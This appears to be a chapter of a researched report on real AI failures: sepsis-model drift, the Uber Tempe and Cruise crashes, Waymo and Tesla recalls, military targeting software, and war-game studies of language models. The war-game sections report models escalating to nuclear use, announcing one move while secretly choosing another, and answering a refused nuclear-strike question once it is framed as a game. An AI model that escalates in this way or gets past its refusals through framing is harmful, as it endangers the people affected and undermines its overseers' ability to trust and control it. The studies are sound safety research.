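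COVID-19 then changed the mix of patients at many hospitals within weeks. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. The number of patients fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%, so the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many. The study did not measure whether the model had become less accurate. The extra alerts may have been accurate, because hospitals had cancelled routine operations and the remaining patients were sicker, but even accurate alerts can be too many for a hospital to handle.

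### The revised model

Epic began work on a new version of its sepsis model in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in 2022. The company also adopted an international definition of sepsis, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review. The new version combines many decision trees, and hospitals can adjust it using their own past records.

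Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems, including Michigan. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version at the same health systems. The improvement is substantial, but the study cannot show whether it came from the new definition, the new type of model or the local adjustment. The alerts may also have prompted doctors to order the tests and antibiotics that the study used to identify sepsis, which would make the model look more accurate.

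The remaining differences between hospitals affect which alarm threshold each one needs. To detect 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed an alarm at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed one at 37. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have missed more cases. At the thresholds that detected 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of patients with an alarm developed sepsis. The new version also gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so the test excluded 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases.

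Wong and colleagues recommend that each hospital test the model on its own patients. They report that in August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. Another model, Sepsis Watch, performed strongly across several health systems, according to the medical review *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, which describes such results as uncommon.

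### Large pretrained models

Large pretrained models, such as those behind chatbots, learn from many kinds of text or images before developers adapt them to a task. Like training on data from several hospitals, this broad training should reduce part of the problem because fewer inputs are completely new to the model. The 2026 results for Epic's software do not test this idea, since its decision trees were trained on hospital records.

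Broad training also makes robustness harder to measure. ImageNet-C tests how a network performs under new conditions only if the network has not trained on similar ones. If a model was trained on images from across the internet, those images probably included plenty of fog, blur and compression. A high score is then useful evidence that the model can handle those conditions, but weaker evidence that it can handle unfamiliar ones.

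More training data from the past cannot show how the relation between inputs and outcomes will change later. Before late 2019, no hospital had records of patients with COVID-19, so even a model trained on every hospital's records would have had no examples of the disease. A hospital can discover such a change only by comparing the model's predictions with what happens to new patients.

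## 2018 to 2026: accidents on public roads and the systems for recording them

Automated driving has become the best-documented case of robots harming the public because crashes on public roads attract police and reporters, and US federal agencies can demand a company's data. Hospital software, by contrast, can fail without anyone noticing.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving the car, a modified Volvo, and a paid operator sat at the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that looks for the causes of accidents without assigning blame, investigated. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) contains this timeline from the car's own records:

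| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Moving along the next lane or stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
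| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; emergency recognised, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | – | Operator took the wheel at 39 mph |

The sensors tracked the woman the whole time, but whenever her classification changed, the software treated her as a new object and discarded her earlier positions, which would have shown something moving steadily across the road. The software could predict that a person would cross away from a crosswalk only if it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian, and it never did so with her.

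Once the software detected the emergency, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber's engineers had added this delay because they feared that false detections would make the car brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but no alarm sounded when it began. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a crash after that second, the software only sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to reduce the impact.

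The delay probably mattered less than the failure to predict her path. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from her when the emergency began. The software also limited how quickly braking could build up, so braking at once would have reduced the impact speed only from 39 to about 35 mph. With the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash, braking at once would have reduced it to about 23 mph.

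The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking system, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the car had no way to resolve conflicting brake commands. Volvo later ran 20 simulations of the crash with its system on, varying how the woman walked. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, but when a British research centre re-created the crash on a closed course with a dummy, the Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed a great deal.

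### The operator and the company

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start responding in time to avoid the crash.

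The agency named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and called it a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people monitor a machine less carefully because it rarely fails. Improving a system can therefore make its human supervisor less reliable. The operator had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving.

In the eleven months to February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule, although supervisors seldom checked the cameras that pointed at them. In the autumn of 2017, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, who did both jobs, so that it could run more cars. Uber's self-driving division also had no safety manager dedicated solely to assessing the risks of road testing. The NTSB listed these weaknesses as contributing causes, along with Arizona's lack of oversight and the pedestrian's decision to cross there, possibly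 while impaired by drugs.

Prosecutors declined to charge Uber with a crime. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

### What the machine-learning account leaves out

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" explains part of the Tempe crash. Uber's engineers had left people crossing between junctions out of the software's predictions, although this behaviour was common. The company's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and it trained its operators to watch for such crossings. The crash therefore only superficially resembles distributional shift, in that a pedestrian appeared where the software did not expect one. The engineers had also written the rules for discarding positions and delaying the brakes, so the software had not learned either rule by itself.

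The 2016 list does not cover operator inattention, such as watching television. Its problem of scalable oversight concerns how a system learns from a few human judgements. In "Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited", first presented at a workshop in 2020, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe compared the vocabulary of AI safety with real incidents. They found that the vocabulary described a range of the problems, but that explaining why systems and their safeguards fail also requires studying the people and institutions around them.

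Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, had already developed a method for doing this. In her book "Engineering a Safer World" (2011), she treats accidents as failures of control and counts managers and regulators as controllers, along with machines. An analyst first lists the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, then diagrams who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back. The analyst next asks whether each control action could cause harm if it is missing, if it is taken, if it comes at the wrong time, or if it lasts too long or too short a time. Finally, the analyst looks for possible causes, such as a controller's false picture of the situation.

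Applied to the NTSB's findings, the method gives:

| Controller | Action that might have prevented the death | What happened | Missing information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving software | Brake | Planned to slow 0.2 seconds before impact | The woman's earlier positions |
| Operator | Take over | Steered 0.02 seconds before impact | An alarm when the emergency began |
| Supervisors | Stop phone use | Rarely watched the recordings | Regular checks on operators |
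| Uber's managers | Keep a backup | Removed the second operator and switched off Volvo's brake | A full assessment of the risks |
| Arizona | Review the company's safety plan | Did not ask for an application | The plan itself |

Leveson looks for controls that would prevent accidents, whereas Perrow thought accidents were inevitable in some complex systems. The table lists several inexpensive controls, including an earlier alarm, but does not show how much each would have reduced the risk. A company needs to know this when it cannot adopt every control at once.

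In February 2019, Zwetsloot and Dafoe used the Tempe crash to argue that the fault lay in Uber's decisions rather than the car's vision. The NTSB's timeline, published nine months later, weakens that argument because it shows that the sensors detected the woman early but the software misclassified her until the end. When Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018, the software recognised her 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. Uber was testing its own repair on a crash it already knew about, so the result is weak evidence that the new software was safe in general, but it does suggest that better recognition and prediction could have saved her.

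The organisational explanation is also right, because Uber could have looked for a solution to the radar conflict before testing on public roads. After the crash, it solved the conflict by changing its radars' frequency. A second operator was a sensible safeguard for a test car, but a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel depends much more on its software.

### Cruise and the missing twenty feet

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and started to pull the car over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is normally a safe response to a crash, but here it added to her injuries.

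Cruise's staff knew about the dragging by the next morning. They showed regulators a video but did not describe the dragging, and the company omitted it from its first written report to the federal government. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. In 2024 the company admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis that December. Better software could have prevented the dragging, but people at Cruise were responsible for the omission, which kept regulators from understanding what the car had done.

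### Waymo's and Tesla's recalls

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety in the United States. For Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, a recall usually means a software update. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus, then drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. Waymo had updated the whole fleet by November 2025. A year later, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, the agency opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents happened after it.

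These reports show that the update did not eliminate the fault, but it may still have made the fault less frequent. Suppose a fleet illegally passes 10 buses in 2 million miles before an update and 20 in 10 million miles after it. Two-thirds of the incidents happen after the update, but the rate falls from five per million miles to two.

The Washington Times (2026) lists 13 cases in April and May 2026 in which Waymo cars drove into closed areas in freeway construction zones, including seven cars in the San Francisco Bay area on one day. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles, according to NHTSA (2026). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes. The software might fail to recognise the zone, which is a perception failure, or it might give too much priority to avoiding other hazards, which is closer to a badly specified objective.

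Waymo resumed freeway service that summer. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), a car-enthusiast site's summary of the next filings, reports 11 more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles then called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" and banned it. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, the company stopped freeway driving across the country and recalled its cars again. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these closed-lane incidents.

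A second recall that November followed a collision in May. A Waymo car had stopped at the signal of a police officer directing traffic. According to AutoSpies, passing traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward into another vehicle. As in Tempe, the software apparently failed to use what the sensors had detected moments earlier. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes another recall, of cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads.

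Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" requires the driver to watch the road at all times, so operator inattention is again a problem. In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating 2.88 million Teslas with the system. According to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2025), the agency had 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. In six of the crashes, the car had entered a junction on a red light.

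In March 2026 the agency expanded to about 3.2 million cars a separate investigation into whether the system detects poor visibility and warns the driver. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) attributes the expansion to nine crashes, one of them fatal. That October, a Tesla drove through a closed freeway in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with the system on, but investigators had not confirmed that it was active.

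Lambert (2026) reports in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* that NHTSA is reviewing a petition about Tesla's fleet of roughly 1,000 robotaxis. The agency still has to check the allegation that they speed in school zones.

### Are the cars safer than people?

A fair comparison of automated and human drivers requires the number of crashes per mile for each on similar roads. A list of the automated systems' failures is not enough, because people also drive through red lights and into closed lanes.

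Waymo has published the most detailed comparisons with human drivers. A 2024 study by its researchers in Traffic Injury Prevention covered 7.1 million miles without a human driver. They found about 0.6 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with 2.8 for human drivers in the same cities. A 2025 study by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues in the same journal extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles, up to January 2025. They found 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than they would expect from human drivers, and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians.

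Waymo employees wrote both studies, though the crash reports are public and other researchers can check them. The figures for human drivers are less certain because police never learn of many minor crashes, and researchers must estimate how many are missing. The studies also cover only miles driven before the freeway failures of 2026, in a few cities, most of which have mild weather. The studies give good reason to think that Waymo's cars injured fewer people than human drivers would have in those places, but they don't show how the cars perform elsewhere.

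In Tesla's published comparisons for supervised driving, a low crash rate reflects both the software and the driver, who can correct the software's mistakes.

### Why testing cannot settle rare harm

Deaths are much harder to compare than injuries because they are so rare. In "Driving to Safety" (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far cars would have to drive to prove themselves. In 2013, American traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. If r is the chance of a death in one mile, the chance of none in n miles is:

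(1 − r)ⁿ

To show with 95% confidence that the cars are no worse than this, n must be large enough that cars with exactly the human rate would have only a 5% chance of avoiding any death:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to cover the required 275 million miles. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Even cars five times safer than human drivers would have only a 55% chance of completing the first 275 million miles without a death. Waymo's 56.7 million miles are about a fifth of the 275 million.

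The formula also assumes that accidents happen independently, which is doubtful when every car runs the same software. Seven Waymo cars drove into construction zones on one day because they shared a weakness. If deaths averaged the human rate but always came in groups of five, the cars would have a 55% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and the required distance would rise to almost 1.4 billion miles.

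Software updates also complicate the statistics, because miles driven with the old version are evidence about the new one only if the update has not introduced a new fault. But a company that avoided all updates to keep its statistics valid would leave known faults in place.

Injury crashes are common enough to measure within a few years. Using them to predict deaths assumes that a similar proportion of crashes are fatal whether a machine or a person is driving, which may be wrong. Tests on closed courses and in simulators are useful for hazards that engineers think of. Uber's engineers, for example, could have tested whether their car stopped for a person with a bicycle.

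### Recording what goes wrong

Since June 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving or advanced driver-assistance system was active within 30 seconds of the impact. The original order gave them one day to report the most serious crashes, and a 2025 revision extended this to five days. The order covers crashes that never make the news, but companies do not have to report how many miles their vehicles drove. They can also ask the agency to withhold crash descriptions as confidential, which Tesla did for years.

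Even complete crash reports can fail to reveal a weakness in the software. Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and incidents in the 18 months before the Tempe crash. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car, so the reports gave little sign that the software could not predict where pedestrians would cross.

The AI Incident Database covers all uses of AI. Members of the public submit news articles and other reports, and editors group those about the same event into one incident. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents in the database for 2024. The OECD monitor's total for that year was more than ten times as high because the database and the monitor collect and define events differently.

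Neither can provide an accident rate. The number of recorded events is roughly:

uses of AI × harmful events per use × share of events that reach the record

The OECD's monthly average rose by about half between 2025 and the first eight months of 2026. This could mean that AI became more dangerous, that people used it more or that journalists reported more of its failures. Journalists are more likely to report a robotaxi blocking a fire engine than a hospital program missing a few extra cases of sepsis, which may never appear in the records. The records are still useful for finding kinds of failure that engineers had not considered.

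In 2021, Arnold and Toner proposed a national repository of AI accidents and near misses, modelled partly on the NTSB's aviation database. They suggested that the government protect commercial secrets in the reports, set common reporting standards or require some disclosures. Reports of near misses would have been useful in Waymo's case, since its cars entered closed lanes many times without hitting anyone.

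Confidentiality encourages companies to report, but it can hide failures from researchers and the public. NTSB investigations are a useful compromise because the agency publishes its findings, while the law bars people from using its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Cruise's false report suggests that investigators need access to the original recordings as well as voluntary disclosures.

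Arnold and Toner also wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology to build a national testbed, with shared data and software for testing AI systems under difficult conditions. For driving, the testbed could turn each reported failure, such as one involving an officer hidden by passing traffic, into a test for every company's cars. These tests could not prove that deaths will be rare, for the reasons Kalra and Paddock gave, but they would make one company less likely to repeat another's known mistake. Arnold and Toner recommended sharing such work with allies and possibly with China, which faces the same accident risks.

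## 2017 to 2026: machine learning enters weapons and command

The Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 recognised missiles by criteria that engineers had written. In April 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven to develop software that learns its own criteria from labelled images. American drones over Iraq and Syria were recording far more video than analysts could watch, and Maven's software marked vehicles, buildings and people for them to check.

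Errors are harder to explain afterwards when a system has learned its criteria from data. Investigators could read the Patriot's criteria and see that they were too broad, but a neural network stores what it has learned as millions of numbers, so an investigator cannot look up its rule for recognising a tank.

### Documented uses and disputed claims

Armed forces use image recognition to find targets. Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that such software had helped find targets for more than 85 American air strikes in Iraq and Syria that month, and that people checked its suggestions. It also reported that soldiers of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified tanks 84% of the time, while the Pentagon's Maven system was right about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in snow.

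It is less clear how much drones decide by themselves. In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so some drones carry software for the last part of the flight. The pilot marks a target on the screen, and the software tracks its image and steers towards it without further contact. Because a person chose the target, such a drone is not an autonomous weapon in the strict sense. It would be one if the software could pick another target after losing the first. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, wrote in 2025 that autonomous guidance raises a drone's chance of hitting its target from 10–20% to 70–80%. Outsiders cannot check such figures without published trials.

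A better-known claim came in 2021, when a United Nations panel wrote that forces in Libya had used the Turkish Kargu-2 drone, programmed to attack without a data link to its operator. The panel did not establish that a drone had selected and killed anyone without human approval, but many news reports described this as the first time a machine had attacked people on its own. The manufacturer said that an operator has to choose the target. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information often still doesn't show how much people were involved in a particular attack.

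Language models entered military planning later. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites a report that the Pentagon was testing five of them in a simulated conflict by July 2023. Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the American armed forces on a larger scale. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), its chief executive listed intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the uses. The Washington Post reported in March 2026 that the Pentagon was using Claude to support its bombing campaign in Iran, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. These accounts don't show whether the models' output changed any decision to attack.

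### Accidents particular to war

Unlike pedestrians around a self-driving car, an enemy has every reason to confuse a machine-learning system, and will look for whatever its training data left out. Scharre's "Four Battlegrounds" (2023) describes a test in which engineers spent six days training a robot to detect approaching marines, then challenged eight marines to reach it unseen. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and one disguised himself as a fir tree. The robot detected none of the eight, because it had learned to recognise people walking.

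The same weakness could make a weapon attack the wrong target. For example, if an enemy disguised a missile launcher as a bus, the software might learn to treat buses as launchers. An attack on a bus would then be an accident for the weapon's users, even though the enemy caused the error deliberately. Ordinary test images would not reveal the problem, so a useful test needs people who are trying to fool the system, as the marines were.

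Armed forces also have few examples of the conditions that matter most. In 2021 the American general Daniel Simpson described an experimental targeting program that had learned to find a single missile seen at an angle. When it received images of several missiles from almost directly above, it was right about 25% of the time while reporting 90% confidence. Hospitals encountered the same kind of distributional shift with sepsis software, but they see new patients every day, while an army may have only a few photographs of an opponent's newest vehicle.

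The formula that Kalra and Paddock applied to cars can also be used to estimate how much testing a targeting system needs. Showing with 95% confidence that the system's error rate is below 1% takes about 298 trials without an error. If its performance may differ across five kinds of terrain, four kinds of weather and three viewing angles, testing all 60 combinations to that standard takes nearly 18,000 trials. An army can run many of these in simulation, but it then has to show that the simulated vehicles look enough like the real ones.

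People who check a machine's suggestions may defer to it, as the Patriot crews did. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 published an account by six Israeli intelligence officers of a program called Lavender, which scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to armed groups. They said that it had marked as many as 37,000 people, that the army knew that about 10% of them were marked in error, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. If those figures are right, the list contained about 3,700 errors, and checking the person's sex would have caught few of them. The Israeli army denied using a system to identify terrorists and said that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence. Nobody outside the army has been able to examine the program.

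In an experiment published in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how much people defer to AI. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or a program. People who knew nothing about AI tended to distrust the program slightly. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were members of the public, so the size of the effect may differ among trained crews, but a short course on AI could plausibly make an operator more likely to trust a program too much.

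Opposing systems could also react to each other faster than anyone can intervene. Suppose each side's software answers an attack with one that is k times as strong. The nth reply is then kⁿ times as strong as the first attack. If k is 1.2, the 20th reply is 38 times as strong, and if k is 0.9, it is about an eighth as strong. When attacks are escalating, leaders have almost three weeks to intervene before the 20th reply if each reply takes a day, but only 20 seconds if each takes a second. This can happen without either program malfunctioning, since each may be following a reasonable instruction to respond slightly harder than the enemy did.

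Trading programs have already escalated in a similar way. On 6 May 2010, automated sellers reacting to one another helped push American share prices down by about 9%, though prices recovered much of the loss within minutes. An exchange stopped the slide in one important market by suspending trading for five seconds. Scharre points out that no outside authority can suspend a war. There is no public record of opposing weapons escalating in this way, so the evidence for this danger comes from markets and simulations.

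### Language models in simulated crises

Rivera and colleagues ran one of the first large simulations in which language models made decisions for countries. In each run, one model played all eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days. Each day, a nation could send messages and choose up to three of 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear strike. Another language model then described the consequences. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios (no initial conflict, an invasion and a cyberattack) and ran each combination ten times, for a total of 150 simulations.

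They sorted the actions into six levels of severity and gave level x a score of:

2ˣ − 4

De-escalation therefore scores −2, an ordinary action 0, military posturing 4, non-violent escalation 12, violence 28 and nuclear attack 60. A nation's escalation score for the day is the sum over its actions. In the scenario without an initial conflict, the results were:

| Model | Average escalation score | Violent actions | Nuclear attacks |
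|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.8 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 20.9 | 2.0% | 0.21% |
| Claude 2.0 | 4.8 | 0.03% | 0% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 4.4 | 2.6% | 0.20% |
| GPT-4 Base | 19.1 | 5.7% | 7.1% |

Every model escalated at first, often in sudden jumps, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over the 14 days. GPT-4 Base's stated reason for one nuclear strike was "We have it! Let's use it." That model had not been trained to follow instructions and avoid harm, so it does not represent the models that companies sell.

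A weakness of the score is that it adds up actions, so taking fewer actions can lower it. Llama 2 Chat has the lowest average in the table because it took fewer than half as many actions as GPT-3.5, although it chose violence more often. The score also counts seven military gestures as much as one attack. Rivera and colleagues called their work a proof of concept, and the models they used are now several generations old.

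In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of the experiment with a small model, Mistral 7B, running each condition ten times. Making the model's choice of words less random reduced its average escalation score by 48%. An instruction of fewer than 50 words, telling it to think about de-escalation before acting, reduced the score by 57%. The nuclear attacks, about six in the ten original runs, disappeared. Elbaum and Panter concluded that calls to restrict language models in national security were premature.

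Elbaum and Panter's result shows that users can influence a model with little effort, but it is less reassuring than they suggest. The simulated nations still escalated, though less, and the study did not measure whether they achieved their other goals, as Elbaum and Panter acknowledge. If 50 words can more than halve the escalation score, an officer who wants to look resolute might be able to raise it with a prompt of similar length.

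*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested newer models in a more elaborate game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They had 30 options, to which Payne assigned values from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for full strategic nuclear war. The models saw descriptions of the options but not their values.

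The table gives the share of each model's 14 appearances in which it reached at least the level shown:

| Model | Nuclear alerts or posturing | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of a strategic strike | Full strategic war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Seven per cent is one game, so the last column records three events. Gemini chose full strategic war once. GPT-5.2 never chose it, but two of its already extreme moves became full nuclear war through random accidents, which Payne had programmed to occasionally replace a move with a more aggressive one. The side that had the accident knew it was one, but the opponent saw only the attack. At least one accident occurred in 86% of the games, and some models later treated their own accident as a chance to look dangerously unpredictable.

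No model used any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a time limit and in all of its games with one. Payne notes that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the rest of the scenario. Still, a test without time limits would have made GPT-5.2 look restrained.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) replaced the long game with a much larger number of single decisions. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers turned these into 9,514 questions by changing which country had to decide and adding sentences that raised the pressure. Eight models answered each question five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

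In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% (ERNIE) to 23% (GLM) of answers. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers. The rate depended more on the country being advised than on the sentences added to increase pressure. It averaged 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States, while the added sentences raised no model's rate by more than about eight percentage points. Some of the difference between countries may reflect their real policies. In a check of the models' written reasons, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

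The models often gave different answers when asked the same question again. All five answers agreed for only 43% of escalation questions, and for 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs but not others. Gemini was the most consistent model, but it also chose nuclear use most often.

### Do simulations predict real decisions?

The main objection to these experiments is that they make models choose from a fixed list of options. Real military staffs can ask for more information, consult allies or negotiate privately, and a person makes the decision. Jensen and colleagues themselves write that their format is "not an approximation of use". When they added "none of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 19% of the escalation answers, usually to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them.

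Models may also behave differently because they treat the situation as a game. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine models each made the last move in a conflict over a fictional resource. Several models refused to answer when asked simply whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine played when the same choice was a move in an academic game. The experiment varied only the language of the prompt, and Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often in Japanese than in English. The refusals suggest that simulations overstate how readily a model would recommend a strike if a general asked it outright. But staff officers also use exercises to plan, so they could easily phrase a real question as a game.

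Human answers to the same simulations would help in judging the models, but Jensen and colleagues have none. They cite an earlier study that simulated a conflict between the United States and China without nuclear options and found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) gives models the same briefings and options as people in crisis exercises originally designed for training. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) compares models' choices with records of territorial disputes between superpowers from 1945 to 2015. A comparison with historical records is not possible for nuclear war, because two nuclear powers have never fought one.

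The rate of nuclear attacks in a simulation is therefore not an estimate of the chance of war, and the ranking of models may change with the scenario. The inconsistency is harder to dismiss, because an officer who asks a planning tool the same question twice needs to know why it recommends a threat the first time and restraint the second. Reducing the randomness would make the tool's answers repeatable, but they could still be wrong.

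A military model can be given the wrong goal, just as a trained agent can be given a faulty reward. *WARBENCH* (2026), a set of tests for models in military decisions, warns that judging models only by enemy casualties or captured territory could repeat the mistakes of past wars of attrition. A plan can do well on both measures and still lose the war or break the law.

### Rules for autonomous weapons

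The Pentagon revised Directive 3000.09 in January 2023, keeping the 2012 standard on human judgement and still banning no type of weapon. The new version adds the department's ethical principles for AI and a working group to advise on reviews. Developers have to test weapons in realistic conditions against "adaptive adversaries", which addresses the problem the marines exposed. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need, which is also when test data is most likely to be scarce.

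The UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, by 152 votes to 4, and another a year later, by 166 to 3. Both express concern and start consultations, but neither is binding. The negotiations that could produce binding rules take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that already restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A group of government experts has worked on autonomous weapons there since 2017. The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

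The convention's review conference met in Geneva in November 2026. Before it began, the experts had agreed on elements of a possible set of rules, but not on whether the rules should be binding. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 states wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. Ukraine, whose army depends heavily on drones, was among the states that supported or would accept a treaty, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russian objections to the rules of procedure also led to several formal meetings being cancelled.

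The talks ended before dawn on 21 November with a compromise that gives the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling the outcome a "significant achievement". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a General Assembly committee a month earlier. The group now has a mandate to write rules after more than a decade of discussing them, but any state that objects in 2028 can still block the result.

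Some observers and former officers want governments to prepare talks outside the convention, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). Supporters of bans on landmines and cluster munitions took that path and quickly obtained treaties in 1997 and 2008, but the United States and Russia joined neither.

The Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can predict, as well as those that target people. The first ban would guard against accidents, and engineers could in principle satisfy it with better designs, but the second would apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake.

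### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Technology companies have tried to set their own limits. After thousands of employees protested in 2018, Google let its Maven contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in 2025. Anthropic supplied the military widely but excluded the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded that its AI suppliers accept "any lawful use".

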